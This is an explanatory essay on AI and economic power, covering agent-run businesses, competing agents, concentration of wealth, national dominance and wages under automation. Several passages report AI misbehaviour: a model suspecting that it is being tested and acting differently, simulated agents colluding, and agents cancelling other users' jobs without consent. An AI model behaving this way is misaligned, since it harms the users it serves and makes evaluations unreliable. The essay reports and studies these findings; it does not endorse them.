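Andon Labs tried again on November 30, 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business was given resources including a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and the ability to create further agents, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). No human could help. All fifteen businesses lost money. Claude's businesses made eleven of the twelve sales recorded in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. One Claude business sold funeral programs and lost $503. Astra came first with no sales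 and an average loss of $89. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data.

The gap between $15,515 and nothing exaggerates the difference between simulation and reality. The simulated models had a year and a machine in a busy spot, while the real businesses had to find an idea and customers within 77 hours, and most human founders would probably have lost money too. Still, the simulation leaves out much of what makes business hard. A formula generates customers from the price, the season and the weather, so the models don't have to persuade anyone to want a drink.

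Simulated shops are also poor evidence of how often AI systems would collude in a real market. No court or regulator can punish a cartel in the Arena, and no new seller can arrive to undercut it. The online profile *Andon Labs* quotes instructions for one set of games saying that all but the most profitable agents would be shut down, which would encourage ruthlessness. Models can also tell that they are in a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 recalled the benchmark's paper, suspected that failing suppliers were traps and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Its low score may therefore understate its ability, and it may behave differently in a real shop. The simulations do show that current models can find these strategies without instruction, including making a rival dependent, and will use them under some conditions.

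### Agents that share a scarce resource

Many people will probably have AI agents that compete for the same things on their behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and agents traded the books after a short chat with each person about their taste in books. Anthropic then reran the markets with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's bargaining results more than the instructions did. If this holds for more valuable goods, people with better models will get better deals, no matter how carefully others instruct their agents.

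In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens to the group as a whole. They gave up to five models 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a shared food order. Either a single agent served everyone, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The table shows the results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome. In the table's clinic scenarios, facts about the patients arrived over several calls.

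| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Queue for a software release | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic calendar | Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |

The separate agents failed mostly because they were passive. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents were more aggressive, and cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so judging runs by total output would have rewarded it.

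Agents can also waste a resource by all making the same reasonable choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine identical agents choosing between two services that could together complete eight jobs. After they all learned that the first service was working again, each could sensibly pick it, but if all nine did, the second went unused. If each had instead picked the first service with a probability of 81%, they would have completed more jobs, about 7.3 on average.

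Results like these give people a reason to hand a shared resource to one system, which would then control everyone's access to it. But Paliskara and colleagues also found ways to improve the teams while every user kept their own agent. Claude teams of four and eight did better on the computing budget than the single agent when a lead agent was told to rank jobs by value. In the clinic, better instructions alone raised the Opus 5 team's success rate across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. These fixes require someone with the authority to appoint a lead or set rules for everyone, and a market of strangers' agents may have no such person.

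## How a fast-growing owner overtakes the rest

The AI-run company that owned the village well bought the stream and most of the fields within twenty years. It could do this without taking anything from anyone because it kept growing faster than its neighbors.

### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose a group of newcomers owns 1% of all wealth and everyone else owns the other 99%. The newcomers' wealth grows at a rate g and everyone else's at a rate r. After t years, the ratio of the newcomers' wealth to everyone else's is

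(1/99) × e^((g − r)t)

The ratio of the newcomers' wealth to everyone else's grows exponentially at a rate of g − r, the difference between the two growth rates, for as long as that difference lasts. If the newcomers start with 1% of all wealth, they will own half of it after ln(99)/(g − r) years. If their wealth grows at 25% a year and everyone else's grows at 5%, with continuous compounding, that takes 4.6/0.20, or about 23 years.

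| Years | Newcomers' share of all wealth | Everyone else's wealth, as a multiple of what they started with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 7% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 36% | 2.7 |
| 23 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 30 | 80% | 4.5 |
| 40 | 97% | 7.4 |
| 50 | 99.6% | 12 |

Nobody gets poorer in this scenario. After fifty years, the original owners are twelve times as rich as they were, but they own less than half a percent of total wealth, so their disempowerment is purely relative. The change is easy to miss in the first decade, when it would be easiest to stop.

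A smaller starting share delays the newcomers far less than slower growth does. If they started with 0.1% of all wealth instead of 1%, they would still reach half in about 35 years. If they started with 1% but grew only two percentage points faster than everyone else, they would need 230 years. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether a wide gap in growth rates can last for decades.

Growth here means growth in wealth after spending. If a family earns 25% on its wealth and spends four-fifths of that income, its wealth grows by 5%. That is the same rate as for a family that earns 5% and spends nothing, so both fall behind a faster-growing owner equally fast. An AI-run company that pays no dividends can therefore outgrow human investors who earn the same return but must spend part of it on living expenses.

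Two things could close the gap. First, returns usually fall as a fortune grows, because the best opportunities run out. The example also requires the whole economy to be growing at about 21% a year by year 30, which may not be possible. Second, the slower group could buy shares in whatever is growing faster, which would remove most of the gap if everyone could do it early and at a fair price.

### Value leakage

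The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that people could buy in successfully. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) responds to those who expect humanity to live comfortably off its investments while AI does the work. Millidge argues that people would lose their dominant position even if they owned all the capital at the start and everything stayed peaceful.

Much of the argument depends on value leakage, the part of new wealth that existing owners fail to capture and newcomers keep. If the owner of a village well charges everyone $1 for a bucket of water, a household that would have paid $5 keeps $4 of value. To capture all of that value, the owner would have to know what a bucket was worth to each household and charge that amount.

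According to Millidge, feudal landlords came close to this because the yield of a field was predictable and tenants had nowhere else to go. But a landlord who rented a field to a factory builder had little idea what the factory would earn, while the builder could estimate it much better. New technology makes profits hard to predict, so owners probably miss out on the most profit when the economy is changing fastest.

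If the owners lose 1% of their share in each round of investment, they have 0.99^n of it left after n rounds, so they lose half in about 69 rounds. Millidge thinks the real loss is far greater and that incumbents probably capture less than half of new value, and expects faster growth to shorten the rounds.

This result depends heavily on what the 1% is a percentage of. Losing 1% of one's whole share every round is a heavy loss. But if the owners miss only 1% of the growth, so that their wealth grows at 99% of the economy's rate, their share halves only after total wealth has doubled a hundred times, which would multiply it by about 10^30. If they miss 10% of the growth, it takes ten doublings, and if they miss half of it, it takes two. Millidge calls it "essentially mathematically impossible" to keep ownership of a growing economy without capturing all the new value. That is true in the very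 long run, but if owners miss only a small part of the growth, their share would shrink far too slowly to matter, so the argument works only if they miss a large part.

Millidge gives five reasons for thinking that ownership won't keep people in charge. Two are leakage and the dilution that comes with rapid growth. Another is that capital changes form. It was mostly farmland before the Industrial Revolution, and increasingly factories and railways afterwards. Someone who owns a house and some shares today may own little of what matters in an AI economy, such as computing power or the AI systems themselves.

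Millidge thinks it is impossible in practice for other owners to keep up by buying a little of everything. Index funds follow established companies, while most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones. Many of these new companies need little outside money, so they sell few shares.

Millidge argues that owners have little control over what they own. A company's managers know far more about it than its shareholders, who may own small stakes in a thousand companies and follow none of them. AI managers would think faster and know more, so people might lose control of companies long before they lost their shares in them.

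### Who keeps what leaks

Leakage reduces humanity's share only if the newcomers who keep the value aren't human. The industrialists could keep what the landlords missed because the law let them own property, which it doesn't currently let AI systems do. As long as only humans can own property, humans own everything, even if most of them invest badly. If investors fail to see which AI company will succeed, for example, the gains go to its founders, employees and customers, who are all people or companies that people own.

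Four of Millidge's reasons explain how today's owners could lose out to other people, but they apply to humanity losing out to AI only if AI systems can acquire resources for themselves. Lawmakers might grant the systems property rights, as some legal scholars have proposed, or the systems might steal. But Millidge concedes that companies have little direct incentive to build AI agents that work on their own behalf, and expects such agents to come from mistakes, malicious people or a slow increase in autonomy.

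The weakness of owners compared with managers doesn't depend on that assumption, because Christiano's investors lose control even though they keep their shares. This makes it the most worrying of the five if the law stays as it is.

Retirees show that people can live well on what they own without working. Most know very little about the companies in their pension funds, yet the managers of those companies don't take their money. The law protects it, and a company that stole from its shareholders would struggle to raise money again. If all humans retired, they could live on a small part of a very productive economy. At a return of 25% a year, savings of $100,000 would bring in $25,000.

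AI-run companies could also treat their owners better than human-run companies do. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, the managers would have no interests of their own, and each investor could have an AI adviser as well informed as the managers. New companies would belong to people from the day they were founded. Humanity as a whole would then not lose wealth or control for any of the five reasons.

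But retirees have protections that humanity might not have. The workers who support them often love them and expect to retire one day too. Retirees also vote. An AI workforce would have no such stake in the arrangement, so the safety of people's wealth would depend entirely on AI systems staying obedient and governments being willing to enforce the law.

### What happened to the British aristocracy

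Millidge's main historical example is the landed aristocracy in the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when canals, railways and factories needed enormous investment, so they should have been able to buy the new economy. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players, even in many countries that had no violent revolution.

Farmland in Britain lost its dominant share of capital in this way. Farming made up about 60% of the country's capital in 1832, but less than 25% by 1885 and less than 10% by 1912, according to *Agriculture, 1860–1914* (2008). By the formula above, other capital had to grow only about three percentage points a year faster than farm capital from 1832 to 1885, and about four points faster from 1885 to 1912, to produce these falls. Cheap imported grain contributed to the later fall by pushing down rents.

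But the great landowners held on for a surprisingly long time. The historian Eric Evans describes them as "far from eclipsed" in the first phase of the Industrial Revolution. Those with more than about 10,000 acres strengthened their position, largely at the expense of smaller landowners. Jones notes that estates of that size covered a quarter of England by the 1870s. *Unequal English Wealth since 1670* (Lindert, 1986) found that the landowners and merchants at the top pulled further ahead of the middle classes during the century of industrialization.

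Elite families also kept their position after land lost its importance. In *Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012*, Clark and Cummins (2015) tracked the wealth at death of 18,869 people with rare surnames and found that families' wealth was still correlated five generations apart. *Surnames and social mobility in England, 1170–2012* used attendance at Oxford and Cambridge to measure status, and estimated a correlation of 0.7 to 0.9 between one generation and the next, with no change over the centuries. At a correlation of 0.8, a family keeps about a third of its advantage after five generations.

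These studies measure how families rank against each other, and a rare surname isn't a title, so they don't reveal how much of the nation's wealth the old aristocracy kept. They do count against the idea that an economic revolution sweeps away everyone who was rich before it. The likeliest explanation is that many families moved their money and their children into whatever was growing. An aristocrat's son could become a banker, but a person can't become an AI system, so humanity would have to rely on moving its money. (Millidge hopes that people will eventually merge with AI and stop being outcompeted.)

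The example also supports Millidge's more hopeful claim that losing relative power need not make anyone poorer. Someone with a modest fortune and a house in the country today has better medicine and easier travel than a powerful lord had a few centuries ago. Millidge thinks almost everyone could live in great abundance while humanity's share of the economy shrank towards zero.

### If people keep the capital but few of them own it

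In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that even if people continue to own the capital, it would end up with a small number of them.

Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are little use without extra hands, so when the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Full automation would remove this correction, because robots stay useful however many there are.

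Capital is already very unequally distributed. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorer half own 1%. About 50% of the poorer half's wealth is real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy.

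Trammell and Patel estimate that if everyone then paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and suffered no sudden losses, the Gini coefficient for income would settle at something like 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

When some owners save more or earn higher returns than others, their share of the total grows. If the richest 1% increased their shareholdings two percentage points a year faster than everyone else, they would go from owning 54% of all shares to 90% in about a century. With a difference of ten points, it would take only twenty years.

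Trammell and Patel expect investors' returns to differ because many of the fastest-growing companies are private, and only large investors can buy into them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. In the long run, wealth would go to those who started richest, saved the most and took the right amount of risk. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back by working. Trammell and Patel conclude that only heavy taxes on capital could prevent extreme inequality.

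Ben Thompson replied in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that this future sounds wonderful for everyone. He argues that if robots can do every job, they can supply everyone with everything, so it may not matter who owns them. He also expects people to keep paying for things because a human made them.

The first point doesn't show that people would get what robots could make. The well could supply every household in the village, but the households went thirsty when the bottling company outbid them for the water. Someone with no wages and no shares would have to rely on generosity or on a government that redistributes wealth. Either might be enough, since a tiny fraction of such an economy could support everyone, but abundance doesn't guarantee either.

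Thompson also objects that such capable AI seems unlikely to remain under human control and the property laws of 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a stronger version of this argument in *Dos Capital*. Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but sees no reason to expect that people would keep the capital, or that the law would protect holdings of any size forever. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems would be the best investors and end up with nearly all property if they could own it, and would find it very difficult to do business if they couldn't.

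This second difficulty seems manageable, because employees already trade on behalf of companies without owning the goods, and the proposed A-corps would let AI systems do the same. The doubt about property law is harder to answer, because people who no longer contribute to the economy may have little influence over whoever enforces their property rights.

Mowshowitz doesn't object to inequality in itself, and would gladly live in a world where other people owned galaxies if it came with a thousand times more wealth and an end to aging. The danger is that the very rich turn their wealth into power. On this view, the future Trammell and Patel describe is tolerable only if most people keep some political control after losing nearly all their share of the economy.

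### Whether one country could outgrow the world

Economies that all grow at the same rate keep the same shares of world output forever. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how AI could change this. Once machines can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more workers as well as more tools, so a larger economy may grow faster than a smaller one. In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives

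Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant. Suppose one country has 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year at first, while another has 40% and grows at 4%. The larger country has 69% after ten years, 86% after fifteen and 98% after sixteen and a half. The smaller country has by then almost tripled its output. Soon afterwards the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so growth would have to depart from it before then.

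This version leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so a leader with less than half of world output could face a larger bloc. The United States produces about a quarter. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (Its share would reach roughly that level if the ratio of its output to everyone else's grew eightfold.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

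A leader would also have to limit its trade with the countries it wanted to outgrow, though no country can make everything it needs. Many countries carry out essential steps in making advanced computer chips, for example. Forethought thinks a leader could separate its economy gradually and accept slower growth for a while, which might matter little if output were doubling every year.

Copying is a more serious obstacle. Followers can buy a robot and take it apart, and AI companies will want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI system might teach workers in a German factory to build robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. According to a summary of a later RAND study, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, imitation helped erode both Britain's dominance in machinery and America's in semiconductors.

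Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely candidate is an American-led bloc that restricts exports to authoritarian countries. Outgrowing the world would be harder for a single company. A company with $1 trillion of equipment that doubled every month would overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion in nine months. But Forethought doubts that equipment could multiply that fast soon after AI matched human abilities, and governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

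In the RAND study, Sytsma (2026) modeled two competing blocs thousands of times under different assumptions. The follower caught up in about 20% of the runs. The leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years in 39% to 62% of the runs, depending on how long the initial lead lasted and how quickly capital adjusted.

These percentages aren't probabilities. In 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, a lead in AI technology fed its own growth. Sytsma drew the number that controls this effect from a range in which more than 60% of the values produce it, so a different range would have given very different results. The model is more useful for identifying what makes a lead last. When a technology lead didn't feed its own growth, a hundredfold gap was rare, took longer to develop, and came mostly from the leader reinvesting its income in hardware.

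A country that produced 98% of the world's output could outbid everyone else for almost anything on sale. It could pay for far larger armed forces than its rivals and threaten to withhold products that only it made. It might also reach resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could make a temporary lead permanent.

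Economic dominance doesn't imply the ability to compel others, as Sytsma stresses. The other countries would still have their land and factories, could still trade with each other, and in some cases would have nuclear weapons. To control them, the leader would need to make them dependent on its supplies or threaten them with force. The other countries might also act first. Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention, but a country that could see its share of the world economy falling to 2% would have a strong reason to consider it while its share was still close to 40%.

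## What happens to wages when machines can do the work

Most people live on their wages, so as long as their work pays well, it matters less to them that someone else's fortune is growing faster. Work also gives people leverage, because they can refuse to work for an employer who needs them. Kulveit and colleagues include striking and choosing to work in one industry over another among the ways people steer an economy.

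In the United States, the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and wages pay for much of it. People therefore do most of the economy's work and buy most of what it produces, but they could lose both roles if machines did the work for less.

A worker can earn a high wage and still have little bargaining power. If a machine could do the same job for the same money, the employer would lose nothing by losing the worker.

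### Why people could still find something to sell

Suppose a person can bake 2 loaves or sew 1 shirt in an hour, while a machine can bake 10 loaves or sew 20 shirts.

| | Loaves per hour | Shirts per hour | Shirts given up to bake one loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Machine | 10 | 20 | 2 |

The machine is better at both jobs, but the person gives up fewer shirts for each loaf, which economists call a comparative advantage in baking. Working alone for 8 hours, the person could make 8 loaves and 4 shirts. If they bake all day instead and swap 8 of their 16 loaves for 8 shirts, they end up with 8 loaves and 8 shirts. The machine's owner gains too, because the machine takes 24 minutes to sew 8 shirts and would take 48 minutes to bake 8 loaves.

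Some economists take this as strong evidence that most people will still have useful work when machines are much more capable. *Learning more from horse employment history* quotes Joel Mokyr and two colleagues making this argument in 2015. They are right that the owner of a superior machine can still gain by trading with people, because the machine can't do two things at once.

### The most anyone would pay

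Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people can live on what they earn. Suppose an hour of machine time costs $2.50 in computing and power. If the machine can do a person's hour of baking in 12 minutes, for $0.50, nobody will pay the person more than $0.50 an hour. The person can still sell bread, and baking pays better than sewing, which would bring in about 13 cents an hour. But an eight-hour day of baking earns only $4, which isn't enough if the person needs $24 a day, mostly for rent.

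Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies the principle of comparative advantage to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work people can do. It argues that the principle is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy food. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that the principle doesn't ensure that there are as many jobs as people who want them. Very low wages could even eliminate jobs, because employers may not hire people at a wage that leaves them too poorly fed to work, as Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*.

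The person would earn more if computing power were scarce. Suppose the machine's owner could make $25 an hour using it to design drugs. Twelve minutes of baking would then cost the owner $5 in lost drug research, so it would be worth paying a person up to $5 an hour to bake. In this example, people can live on their wages as long as machine time sells for at least $15 an hour. The most a person could earn would fall if machine time became cheaper or the machine baked faster.

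Scarce computing would protect people's income more than it would protect their leverage. If a baker who earned $5 an hour quit, the employer would lose almost nothing, because it could replace each hour of the baker's work with 12 minutes of machine time for the same money. Bakers would have leverage only if so many of them quit together that the price of machine time rose.

### Machines as extra workers

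Korinek and Stiglitz model a machine that substitutes perfectly for a worker. Output depends on capital, K, and on the total amount of labour, which is human labour, H, plus machine labour, M:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Capital here means everything production needs other than human or machine labour, such as buildings and conventional equipment. Adding machine labour while capital stays fixed lowers wages, because each worker has less equipment to work with. It also makes capital scarcer relative to labour, and therefore more profitable. Apart from what the new machine produces, the owners of capital gain exactly what workers lose.

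The table illustrates this with a standard version of the function, in which a third of income goes to capital. Wages are then proportional to the cube root of K/(H + M).

| | Wage, compared with the start | Human workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|
| No machine labour | 100% | 67% |
| Machines do seven times as much work as people | 50% | 8% |
| The same, after capital has grown eightfold | 100% | 8% |

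In the last row, investors have built enough equipment for the larger workforce, and people's wages have returned to their earlier level. But those wages now make up a twelfth of all income instead of two-thirds. If machines and capital keep growing, that share approaches zero even though no one's wage falls. This is relative disempowerment, unless people also own much of the capital.

Wages would not fully recover if production also needed something that investment can't expand, such as land. Suppose a tenth of income goes to land. If total labour and capital both grow eightfold, wages fall by about 19%, and if both grow a thousandfold, wages halve. Better technology could make up for this, but to offset the halving it would have to double what the economy produces from the same inputs.

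Epoch AI expects technological progress to keep wages up for a while, but not forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress must therefore slow at some point, and the scarcity of land and energy would then push wages down. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages had a floor because workers starved if pay fell too low, which made the survivors scarcer. Machines that need less energy than a person would remove that floor, because they could keep working and multiplying at a wage too low for any human to live on.

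Epoch AI guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The argument from physical limits does little to support the 20-year estimate, since those limits may be thousands of years away. A crash that soon would more likely come from machine workers multiplying faster than the factories, roads and railways they need.

### Why wages could rise before they collapse

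Machines won't learn to do every job at once. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and has machines take over the simplest first. In this model, every task contributes to the final product, and doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing too little of another.

In this model, automating a task pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that still need people. It also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks, which lowers the value of those tasks. The upward effect is stronger early on, but the downward effect is stronger later.

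Wages can fall abruptly as machines become able to do more tasks. In one example, capital is ten times as plentiful as labour, and the tasks complement each other strongly. Wages rise until machines can do more than 80% of the tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%. The fall is hard to foresee from labour's share of income, which by the model's formulas is still about 90% when machines can do 80% of the tasks, but only 9% at the end of the fall. At that point there are still tasks that no machine can do, but too few to keep everyone busy, so some people have to compete with machines.

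The example keeps the amount of capital fixed. Korinek and Suh also simulate four scenarios in which people save and invest.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They grow at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
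| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some never | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages in the two AGI scenarios fall to about 64% below their starting level and stay there, while the economy grows 18% a year. In the fourth scenario, wages recover because investment catches up and makes workers scarce again.

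Faster automation can sometimes be better for workers. If some tasks always remain for people, the model's formulas imply that wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages stop growing only if the rate reaches 18%, which is as fast as capital can grow. Because the scenarios differ so much, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) concludes that governments need policies they can adapt as events unfold.

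The most hopeful scenario, business as usual, leaves out resources that can't be expanded. When Korinek and Suh add one that receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital. In other versions of the model, wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, or if AI also speeds up research.

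The model also doesn't show who would be worse off, because it treats everyone as one household that both works and owns all the capital. That household grows richer in every scenario, and its lost wages are small compared with its profits. In the AGI scenarios, someone with no capital would take a pay cut of almost two-thirds.

### Wages after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out what wages would be in the long run if AI could do all valuable work and computing power grew without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must keep increasing for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to increase. Producing energy and growing food are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary.

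Machines end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one of these jobs, the amount done would stay roughly fixed while everything else expanded, which would hold back the whole economy. Moving some machines into that job would therefore be profitable, even if people had a comparative advantage in it.

People can still work alongside the machines, but they earn only the value of the computing power they save. Supplementary workers earn less than it would cost to replace them, so nobody replaces them. Wages therefore stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

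However, Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. Otherwise, some of them could withdraw to a zone without AI, work as they had before, and produce more than they were earning in the wider economy. Total output would then rise, which is impossible if markets already use everyone's work efficiently.

This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh, in whose model workers lose almost two-thirds of their pay. The main difference is the starting point. Restrepo compares life after AGI with an economy that has workers but no computers or other capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after the collapse is exactly what people would earn with no capital. Today's workers earn much more than that because they use equipment that other people mostly own, and they couldn't take it into the zone.

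Restrepo concedes that the argument also fails if the zone has to compete for other scarce resources, such as land. The sum of wages and land rents would still rise, but a tenant could lose while a landlord gained. He expects the harm to be limited because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. But the baker in the example spends mostly on rent, so whether the wage is enough depends on the price of land.

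It is very uncertain how long computing power would stay scarce. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain between 10^16 and 10^18. By those figures, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and their capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match eight billion people. Better software could make computing plentiful sooner, because machines may not need as many operations as a brain to do the same job.

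People would also lose their collective leverage. As Restrepo notes, the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped, because the rest of production depends on their work. After AGI, human work would only add to a much larger amount of machine work. If people earned 2% of all income, a strike by half of them would cut output by about 1%.

### What happened to working horses

In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief compared the future of workers to what had happened to horses. His warning seemed to be coming true in 1982, when unemployment in the United States passed 10%, but unemployment has mostly stayed far below that level since. Most economists now dismiss the comparison. *Learning more from horse employment history* argues that it is worth reconsidering, because horses also benefited from new technology for a long time.

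A horse could pull 50 times as much in a canal barge as in a cart, but England didn't need fewer horses overall, because people shipped far more goods. Railways destroyed the long-distance coach trade. Between Liverpool and Manchester, 29 coaches ran daily in early 1830 and only one by 1833. But trains created more work for horses at each end of the line, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

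Horses were still indispensable to American farming and transport in 1910. Early tractors were huge and couldn't work between rows of growing crops. The Farmall of 1924 could, and later models could do more of a horse's jobs. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1950, the country's horse population was 70% below its peak, and by 1960 it was 85% below.

Comparative advantage didn't keep farm horses in work, because a farmer was better off without a horse once its work was worth less than its upkeep. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to feed, but stables, vets and the farmer's time still cost money.

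The comparison between horses and people fails in several ways:

- Horses owned nothing. People can live on savings, pensions or shares when their work is worth little.
- Horses couldn't vote for a tax on tractors. People can vote to share the gains from automation, for as long as their governments answer to them.
- Horses could only pull and carry. People have moved from farms to factories and then to offices.
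- Farmers decided how many foals to breed. Nobody decides how many people there should be according to the demand for work.
- Horses bought nothing. People are the economy's main customers, so a fall in wages would also hurt the companies that sell to them.

Living costs might also fall further for people than they did for horses. Tractors made feed cheaper but little else that horses needed, while AI could lower the price of most things people buy. A wage that looks tiny today might then buy a reasonable life, though it might not buy enough land or other things that machines can't make more of.

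The first two differences concern other sources of income, so they give little reason to expect wages to hold up. Being able to change trades protects wages, but only while there are trades machines cannot do. Even after narrower inventions had raised demand for horses for centuries, a general substitute made their labour worth less than their upkeep. This is therefore fairly good evidence that the same can happen to workers, but poor evidence about how people would live afterwards.

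### The job market so far

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. A separate monthly count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October.

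The total leaves out companies that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave. In June, Goldman estimated that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month on balance, more than twice the average number of layoffs. But a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, notes little evidence so far that AI is making workplaces more productive.

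AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that there are 319,000 more construction jobs tied to data centers than expected from the normal trend. These jobs last only until construction ends. Total employment fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, though one month's figure is weak evidence of AI's effect.

The job losses are concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August, Goldman found that the effects were limited to a narrow set of industries and workers, but by late October it also saw them in finance, telecoms and administrative services. Young people seem to have trouble getting their first jobs. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study which found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about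 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) that among people who lose their jobs, those aged 35 and over suffer most, and finding new work takes about five weeks longer.

*AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects more layoffs later, because companies have tended to save layoffs from automation for recessions. In the meantime, the bank expects another year of little hiring or firing, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

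These numbers show that AI hasn't already made most workers unnecessary. They don't show which model is right, because they count jobs, while the models predict wages and the labour share. American median wages, adjusted for inflation, hadn't fallen by 2025 as Leontief feared, though they were hardly higher than in 1979. But Korinek and Suh's model could also produce steady wages shortly before a collapse, and horses were still common on American farms in 1940. The pessimistic models are therefore hard to refute with current data, which is also a reason not to be too confident in them.

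### The office jobs that built the middle class

Wages could fall for a large part of the population long before machines can do every job. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), the economist Roger Myerson divides workers into "networkers", who could work from home during the covid-19 pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to work in person. Networkers receive text, data and images over the internet, apply their knowledge and experience to them, and send back new text, data and images. Myerson argues that AI could in principle learn any such job, given enough examples of how experts do it.

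Motors replaced human muscles, but electric communication made human brains more useful by letting people manage resources far away. During the 20th century, a growing share of people worked in the offices of large organizations. Myerson thinks this created a large, literate middle class, which may have helped democracy spread. AI could instead push people back towards looking after local things, while larger organizations run by fewer people manage the world's resources.

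The pattern of losses and gains fits this account fairly well. Marketing and customer service are mostly work for networkers, while the new construction jobs require people on site. But AI-related layoffs are still few, and the construction boom comes from building data centers, so it doesn't show that demand for caretakers will last.

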